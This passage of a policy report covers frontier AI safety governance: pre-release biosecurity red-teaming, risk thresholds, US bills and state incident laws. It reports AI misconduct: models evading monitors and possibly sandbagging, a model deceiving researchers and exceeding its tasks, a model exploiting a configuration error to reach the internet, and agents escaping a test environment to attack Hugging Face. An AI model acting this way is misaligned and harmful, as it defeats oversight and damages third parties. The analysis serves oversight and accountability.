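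### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

In autumn 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found a weakness that ordinary users could not have seen. It received several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent will help get a DNA order past the screening software that suppliers use.

| Version | Separate biology filters | Model's own refusals | Requests refused |
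|---|---|---|---|
| Early version without filters | Off | On | 2.1% |
| Corrected version without filters | Off | On | 100% |
| Three versions with all public safeguards | On | On | 100% |
| Version without biological safeguards | Off | Off | 0% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test even without the filters, so SecureBio expected the same from GPT-6.2 Astra. Instead, the early version almost always complied. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. That reduced the immediate danger, but someone could still have applied the advice to a dangerous sequence.

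SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected one refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The filters in the public versions blocked all these requests throughout, so the weakness in the model's own refusals would not have mattered to most users. It would have mattered if someone had found a way past the filters, or if OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer. Testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness, because the filters would still have blocked the requests.

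The case is a good argument for outside testing, since SecureBio found the problem quickly and OpenAI corrected it before release. The evidence that the correction works in general is weaker, because OpenAI knew by then which test the model had failed, and a perfect score on the same test doesn't show how the model would respond to related requests. A set of questions that OpenAI had not seen would have been a better check.

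Results are harder to judge when a model doesn't clearly pass or fail. When SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on BioTIER, its set of dangerous and harmless biology requests, the model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. Astra was safer but less useful to honest biologists, and these figures don't show whether its safeguards were sufficient, because no agreed standard sets a minimum for either. The answers that got through also differed in how dangerous they were, as SecureBio had pointed out in its earlier test of Sol.

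GovAI wants companies to report both kinds of figures on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk. It also wants a separate judgment for each way of offering a model. A version with the filters off for vetted researchers has different safeguards from the public chatbot, so a good result for one is little evidence about the other.

### Too little time

SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, and a week with the corrected version. For GPT-5.5, it had one week in April 2026, and OpenAI supplied versions with the biological filters switched off. Testing without filters is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it gives no evidence about how well the filters work.

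Some flaws take longer than that to find. Suppose skilled testers find one universal jailbreak for every 500 hours of work on average. Five testers who each work one 40-hour week would put in 200 hours and have a 67% chance of finding none. If 10,000 users each spent an hour looking after release, and were a tenth as effective, they would find about two on average.

Longer collaborations give testers time to develop new attacks and check whether the last correction worked. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI says the two met about once a week and continued to meet through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

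It also takes months, and OpenAI left only 11 weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers could keep working on the safeguards between releases, since much of the system carries over from one model to the next. They would still need time with each new model, because refusals can suddenly disappear, as they did in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Testers whom the company invites

Unless a law requires an outside audit, the developer decides who tests its model, which versions they get and for how long. OpenAI has worked with its private red-teaming organisations through several releases. They know its policies and systems well, which makes them better at finding flaws. But a testing firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer, and a developer could quietly stop inviting its toughest critics.

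SecureBio has rules to protect its independence. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, but it never accepts funding that depends on the result. Its public reports disclose whether it was paid. It doesn't let AI developers control its research. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge some part of a model's ability or safety, it says so publicly.

These are good rules, and publishing the 2.1% figure is some evidence that they work. But they bind only SecureBio. A company that disliked them could hire another firm, and the public might not learn that it had turned SecureBio away. Companies could ease this concern by naming every organisation that tested a model, including any that ended the work early, and by stating how many hours each had.

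Payment can also influence how hard testers try. A firm that receives the same fee whatever it finds has less reason to keep working on a problem after nine days without success. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to pay large sums for successful attacks and to hire testers who have no other stake in the result, such as shares in the company.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is misleading if the model behaves differently in it than it does with real users. AISI cites research showing that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. A model that refused dangerous requests more often during tests would make its safeguards look stronger than they were.

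Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons not to worry about this in 2025. A model would need a goal that led it to help novices cause mass harm, which they thought unlikely. They also thought models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing.

The second reason is much weaker now. OpenAI has concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system while a monitor read its reasoning. When OpenAI also told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught a smaller share of the attacks.

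The first reason still seems sound for misuse, since nothing suggests that Astra has a goal of helping people make weapons. But a model could behave differently in tests without any hidden goal. If its training included many neatly worded dangerous requests, it might learn to refuse those and miss the vaguer ones that real users send. Developers can reduce this problem by building tests from real conversations, as OpenAI does for some of its tests. They can also let testers use ordinary accounts, so that neither the model nor the company's staff can easily tell a test from normal use.

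### Safeguards that fail together

An extra layer of safeguards helps less if it misses the same attacks as the other layers. Suppose a model fails to refuse 100 of 1,000 attacks, and a filter tested on the same 1,000 also misses 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 attacks get past both. If the filter misses the same 100 as the model, all 100 still get through.

A developer that tested each layer alone and multiplied the results would report 10 in both cases. A developer that tested only the complete system would get the right total, but might not notice that one layer had stopped working, as could have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes how developers use both tests, examining safeguards individually to find specific weaknesses and in combination to see how the whole system behaves, and recommends neither test by itself.

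OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of biological requests separately from its filters to try to keep the two from making the same mistakes. This probably helps, but it can't guarantee that their mistakes are independent. If the same experts define what counts as dangerous for both layers, neither will cover a danger those experts overlook.

Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same information. A stolen password can get an attacker past the identity check and make their suspicious requests look like a trusted customer's. If the company has also relaxed its filters for that customer, the filters fail too.

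Most current tests would not reveal a failure of this kind. GovAI finds that they focus on safeguards in the model itself rather than the whole system, which includes access checks and monitoring after release. To test the access checks and monitoring, a company could hire a team to apply for trusted access under false identities. The team would spread a harmless imitation of a weapons project over several weeks and accounts, and see how far they got before an investigator noticed. The investigators should not know when the test is happening.

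## Who decides where the risk levels lie?

For most frontier models, the developer writes the standard its safeguards must meet and also judges whether they meet it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Other organisations also write standards for dangerous AI, but nearly all of them let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Who writes standards now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve that had done so and six that had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Each company decides what its framework contains and when to change it.

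The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how its members test models and design safeguards. The reports help companies use the same terms and methods, but the Forum has no legal power to make a member adopt a particular risk level.

International standards bodies do not set the risk levels either. In 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI. To be certified, an organisation must have a process for assessing AI risks, but it chooses its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, so two companies with very different tolerances for danger could both pass.

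The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice that explains how to do this. They worked from autumn 2024 to July 2025 and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. A developer can sign the code to show that it complies with the law, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The drafters named four dangers that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also required measurable tiers of risk, but each company proposes its own and justifies them to the AI Office.

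China's government sets some levels itself. National Technical Committee 260, which writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024. A provider must test its chatbot on at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider must also test it on at least 300 harmless questions, of which it may refuse no more than 5%. Few Western standards set a numerical limit on how many harmless requests a safeguard may block.

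But these exact figures mostly concern political content, discrimination and privacy, so we can infer little from them about how China would limit help with weapons. In September 2025 the committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* added guidance on more serious dangers, including the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends grading risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, which is much less precise than the rules for chatbots.

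The US government has begun to influence which models are released, but it has not published a standard for doing so. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's later actions amount to a licensing system anyway. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

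That month, five Democratic senators asked the administration which officials judge a model's risk and what law allows them to restrict the model (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), who was one of the five, called the administration's standards "opaque". Without knowing the criteria, developers can't design safeguards to meet them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every company alike.

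### What NIST asks of developers

The most detailed American guidance on misuse comes from NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, is the second draft of a set of voluntary guidelines. It has seven objectives for developers:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model, before building it.
2. Plan which safeguards each dangerous ability would require.
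3. Protect the model from theft, if theft would be dangerous.
4. Measure the model's abilities and let a red team attack the safeguards.
5. Put safeguards in place before release, in proportion to the risk.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

For the first objective, a developer looks at similar models already in use and writes "threat profiles". Each profile describes the attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. For a nerve agent, the tasks might include finding a method, buying the chemicals, making the agent and releasing it. The developer then estimates the model's marginal risk for each profile.

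NIST advises that a red team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and that its practice task should be no harder than the real attack. Otherwise, a developer could mistake the team's failure for proof that the safeguards work.

NIST sets no limit on risk in its guidelines. It tells developers to consider risk in light of their own "organizational risk tolerances" and to review their safeguards when those tolerances change, for example because the expected benefits have grown. A cautious company and a reckless one could therefore both follow every step and make opposite decisions about the same model.

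More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, from July 2024. Schuett, Williams and their colleagues at GovAI submitted comments, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, asking NIST to say more clearly which models it meant. NIST's definition covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good at dangerous tasks. The GovAI group estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of that size, few if any of which posed serious risks. They suggested naming some clear cases, such as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The second draft still uses the old definition.

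They also objected to basing release decisions on a comparison of a risk estimate with a risk threshold. They preferred to let developers use capability thresholds as well, and wanted developers with the most capable models to write a safety framework and a safety case.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called the second draft a marked improvement but wanted NIST to more firmly recommend independent experts, including social scientists. A chemist can judge whether a recipe works, but a criminologist is better placed to judge who would try it. CDT also wanted NIST to make clear that monitoring for misuse doesn't justify reading users' conversations indiscriminately. Companies can use methods that show staff only anonymous, combined data, although these would make it harder to investigate a particular account.

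NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. Comments closed on 15 March, and in June the government renamed the AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that wrote the guidelines, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The guidelines are voluntary for developers, and NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, still presents the second draft as the latest version.

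### Grades for twelve company frameworks

Most standards defer to the companies, so it matters how much the companies' own frameworks commit them to. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. It lost marks for loose wording such as "we may consider".

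The criteria fall into four groups that count equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four, for an average of 34%, the highest of the twelve companies. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

| Group | What it covers | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, new dangers and how they could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
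| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the company publishes | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would gain most on governance, where companies can borrow practices from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audits, and most documented no executive in charge of risk.

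All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. Nearly all also scored close to zero on looking for new kinds of danger, so they could miss a form of misuse that fits none of their existing categories.

A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because the researchers graded only what companies promise in their frameworks. A company could also score well with a threshold set far too high. If Google raised only its governance score, from 12% to 75% (the best available), its average would rise to 36%. That would put it in first place with the same capability thresholds.

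The graders also had a possible conflict of interest, which they disclose. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework they had graded. But the finding about acceptable risk doesn't depend much on the scoring, since anyone can see that the figures are missing from the frameworks.

### Three proposals in Congress

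Three proposals in the US Congress would give the government more say. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation system, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026).

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
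|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who would define the level | Mostly companies and their verifiers, since there are no binding federal safety standards | The regulator, when it approves or rejects a model | The government, in binding safety standards |
| Who would test | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
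| Power over releases | Government can block dangerous models | No release of an advanced model without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

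The July text shows how hard it is to avoid choosing a level. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". But the definition sets no limit on how likely the harm may be, so someone would still have to decide whether the acceptable chance each year was one in 100 or one in 10,000.

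Under an earlier draft, from June, officials would decide where the risk levels lie. CAISI would set the acceptable risk with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the draft.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends the July bill's use of private verifiers. It argues that technical details written into a law would soon be out of date, and that specialist firms have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department. But ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that private firms can never replace the government's own authority to act. ARI's argument is stronger as long as developers choose their verifiers. If one verifier accepts safeguards that take 50 hours to break and another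 demands 500, a developer in a hurry will hire the first. The government could prevent this by setting a minimum that every verifier must apply, but then it would be choosing the level itself.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. Hashim and colleagues think his bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Formalising it would be an improvement if the regulator had to publish its criteria, since companies now have to infer them from individual decisions.

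The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Maloy, the Republican, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities.

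The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At the pace OpenAI kept between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a company could release seven models in that time. Congress would also have to pass the bill first. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

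### A hazard scale modelled on reactors and viruses

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes replacing the companies' separate levels with one national scale. It is a short policy outline that names no sponsor and cites no bill, so it has less standing than the three proposals above.

Under this plan, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would then test whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

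The plan borrows from two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the damage could spread. American laboratories use four biosafety levels. Students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench at level 1, while scientists who study Ebola work at level 4, in sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. In both systems, a higher level requires stricter precautions that everyone in the field knows in advance.

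A common scale for AI would make companies' risk ratings comparable. At present a model could be High under OpenAI's framework and fall between two levels in Google's, so a hospital or an insurer couldn't use the two companies' ratings to judge which model was safer. A common scale would also stop a company from gaining an advantage by setting its levels higher than its competitors do.

The comparison with nuclear material is weaker for measurement, because an inspector can weigh plutonium but has no equally reliable way to measure uplift. A model can also become more dangerous after an inspection if someone finds a better prompt. Published weights also can't be kept behind locked doors, as a virus in a laboratory can.

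Six months may therefore be too short for the whole scale. In a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that much of what such a law would rely on doesn't exist yet, including some of the test methods and a system of certified assessors. Agencies that rush might produce levels as vague as the ones they replaced. They could avoid this by starting with biology and cyberattacks, where tests already exist, and setting a date for the first revision.

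Anthropic already used biosafety as the model for the levels in its first policy, in 2023. Having public agencies define the levels, rather than the developer, would be new.

### Who is best placed to choose?

Companies employ most of the people who know how to test a frontier model, and they see how customers misuse it, but they know much less about weapons. NIST points out that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, so a developer may have no access to the right experts. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says the government has expertise in cybersecurity and weapons defence, as well as secure computers for sensitive tests.

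Governments can hire some of the expertise they lack. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, including computing, that would pay for 200 people. This is enough for a serious testing team, though a single large company could easily outspend it. Money also won't immediately solve the scientific problem. Anthropic (2026) describes the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young, and says it is more confident about some parts of its own policy proposals than others.

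Governments have a clearer advantage in their access to secret information. Intelligence agencies may know which groups have tried to get a weapon and why they failed. International standards bodies can't use such evidence, because their members include rival countries. The public can't check secret evidence, but an agency that relies on it could still publish the risk level it chose and let a small group of legislators or judges examine the reasons.

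A company can rewrite its framework in a day, while the EU code took about nine months to draft and an ISO standard usually takes around three years. But companies don't always act quickly, as OpenAI's overdue framework update showed. The best arrangement is probably a law that sets how much harm is acceptable and rarely changes, with technical levels that an agency can revise every few months.

The worst problem with leaving the choice to companies is that a stricter level can cost them money. A company's public support for regulation doesn't remove this conflict of interest. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was calling for mandatory independent tests and for legal authority to block dangerous models. In October, a leak revealed a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,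 found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* drew attention to the draft's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold is weak evidence against Anthropic, because the FRONTIER Act and California's law use similar ones. The article also reports that the draft would effectively let only the Commerce Department stop a model, which is a better reason for concern because no other agency could step in if the department hesitated.

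Governments have conflicts of interest too. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to the hazard-scale proposal, and American officials want to stay ahead of China. A government that wants to use a powerful model has a reason to judge it safe enough, so outside testers and published criteria would still be necessary if the government took over setting the risk levels.

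### Is acceptable risk a political choice?

In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies urged the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, the groups argue mainly that companies have broken trust by repeatedly releasing products that endanger users and by not being fully open about incidents with unreleased models.

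Even if every AI company were honest, its engineers would have no better claim than a bus driver to decide what risks the bus driver should be exposed to, though they know more about the model. Suppose everyone agreed that a model would save 100 lives a year through better medicine, but would also cause one extra attack every 20 years that killed 1,000 people. Over 20 years, it would save 2,000 lives and 1,000 people would die in the attack. Some people would release the model. Others would refuse, because the victims never agreed to the risk or because an attack can also lead to panic or war, and no experiment can show which side is right.

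As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company without an explicit risk limit sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. The public is then subject to a limit it has not been shown.

Public bodies have stated such limits for other dangers. In its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated chance at a single site was above one in 5,000 a year. California's law and the July FRONTIER bill use a similar number of victims but give no probability.

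Copying the British figure would also require legislators to decide whether the limit applied to each model, each company or the whole industry. If a regulator allowed each of 20 models a one-in-5,000 annual chance of such a disaster, the total annual chance would be about one in 250. An industry-wide limit would be the safest choice, but the regulator would then have to divide a small allowance among competitors.

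One objection to letting politicians set such limits is that they may ignore a danger for years and then overreact to a single attack. An independent agency could make these swings smaller if legislators set the limit and left the tests to it.

The objection that no national government represents everyone at risk is harder to answer. A pandemic that began with help from an American model could kill people in countries that had no vote on the model's release. An international agreement on minimum levels would help, but the United States, the EU and China define even the dangers differently. Until they agree, a national decision is better than a private one, because at least some of the people at risk can vote out whoever made it.

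Putting a government in charge doesn't by itself make the decision legitimate. The American reviews of 2026 involve elected leaders, but if the criteria are secret, voters can't judge them and companies can't contest them. A legitimate process would need a published risk level, a chance for the public to comment before it took effect, and courts that could check whether officials had applied it fairly.

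### When a company moves its own line

A company that sets its own risk levels can change them when a model approaches them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but an outsider would find it hard to rule that out.

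There are also good reasons to move a threshold. Suppose a company treats a score of 50% on a biology test as a sign of danger, then raises the threshold to 80%. The change is sensible if the company found that people who score 60% still can't do the laboratory work, but it may be an excuse if the company's new model had just scored 55%. The published framework would look the same in both cases.

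Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to publish a log of every change, with the reasons. A company could go further and test its next model against both the old level and the new one, so that everyone could see whether the change had affected the decision. It could also apply a weaker level only to models whose training began after the change, so that it would have little reason to lower its standards just to release a finished model.

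A law could make such protections compulsory. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the tasks that the July bill would give a Commerce Department official. One is to define what counts as a "material modification" of a company's framework. If that definition included any change to a capability threshold, a company could no longer treat weakening a threshold as a routine edit.

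Some companies take their competitors' safeguards into account, so a weaker level can also spread from one company to the next. A single government scale would prevent this within one country, but officials who wanted faster releases could raise a level too, and they too should have to publish their reasons.

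## What happens when a company breaks a standard?

When a model fails a company's own safety test, the company is the first to know and usually decides alone what to do. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned upgrade to GPT-6 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

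### Why outsiders can't rely on self-enforcement

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it because, in internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These were faults in the model rather than misuse by a customer, but a company would have to make the same kind of decision about a model whose safeguards against misuse had failed.

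At about the same time, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company's monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Both decisions delayed OpenAI in a fast-moving market, so they are good evidence that its tests can lead it to stop a product.

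They are much weaker evidence about the next model. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, and an outsider can't tell from that comparison what the standard was or whether it will be the same next time. The public also hears mainly about the decisions a company chooses to announce. If a company holds back one model and releases nine, nobody outside can tell whether all nine met the standard.

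OpenAI could probably bear to hold back this model, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could still sell that. A company whose only competitive model had failed would be under far more pressure to release it. OpenAI even decides internally what to disclose. Employees can propose publishing a safety incident, but the company's own Safety Advisory Group handles any dispute.

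### The laws in Europe, California and New York

Three laws allow someone other than the company to act when it breaks a standard. One of them, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
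| What they must report | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents within 15 days | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Who can act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, and a new state office for missing or false registrations |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

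Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU law gives officials the most power. Providers must reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft, and test them, including by attacking them. The code of practice adds deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

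The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company for refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model, and such a refusal is much easier to prove than that a model is dangerous.

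California relies more on the companies' own promises. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), archived by AGORA, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer violates the law if it breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general.

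This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still decides what to promise. It can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can penalise a company for ignoring its framework, but not for setting the risk level too high.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's law. Its main addition is an office in the Department of Financial Services that the large developers will pay for. They must register with the office and renew every two years, and it can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day. The office can also write further reporting rules, so New York could fill some gaps without a new law.

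Both states weakened their penalties before finalizing their laws. Amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York's original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier California State Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

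An invented example shows how much the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a company has yearly revenue of $20 billion and earns $3 million a day from a new model. By ignoring its own framework, it can release the model 30 days early and gain $90 million. In California, a single violation would cost it at most $1 million, so breaking the rule would pay even if the company were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. Breaking the rule would stop paying once the chance of the full fine was above

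90 ÷ 600 = 15%.

A real company would also worry about its reputation and other lawsuits, but California's penalty alone is too small to change the decision.

### Most misuse falls outside the state laws

The two state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that leaves out a lot of misuse. It covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directed a model through an attack on a hospital network, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

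The duty to report is narrower still. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

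If a company found that a customer had used its model to plan a nerve agent attack, but the police arrested the customer before anyone was hurt, the company would probably have no duty to report the case under either law, because nobody was harmed. The activist's break-ins with stolen Claude keys would not have required a report either.

The definition is narrow partly because of an amendment to SB 53, listed in the Assembly's analysis, that limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. A narrow definition spares companies from reporting every blocked request, but near misses are often the best warning that a safeguard is failing, which is why airlines report them. A better rule would require a report whenever a user gets substantial help with a weapon, whether or not anyone is hurt.

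### California sues OpenAI

The first big Californian case over the safety of frontier models arose from an attack on Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models, and did not involve a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models when hundreds of AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

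No person directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was a loss of control rather than misuse. But a state could use the same laws against a company that made false promises about the filters or identity checks it uses to prevent misuse.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws.

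The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. To win on deception, the state has to show that the public was likely to be misled, but it doesn't have to show that any customer lost money.

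The other ground is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Lawyers have traditionally used it against things like polluted water and unsafe buildings. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests put any computer connected to the internet at risk, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

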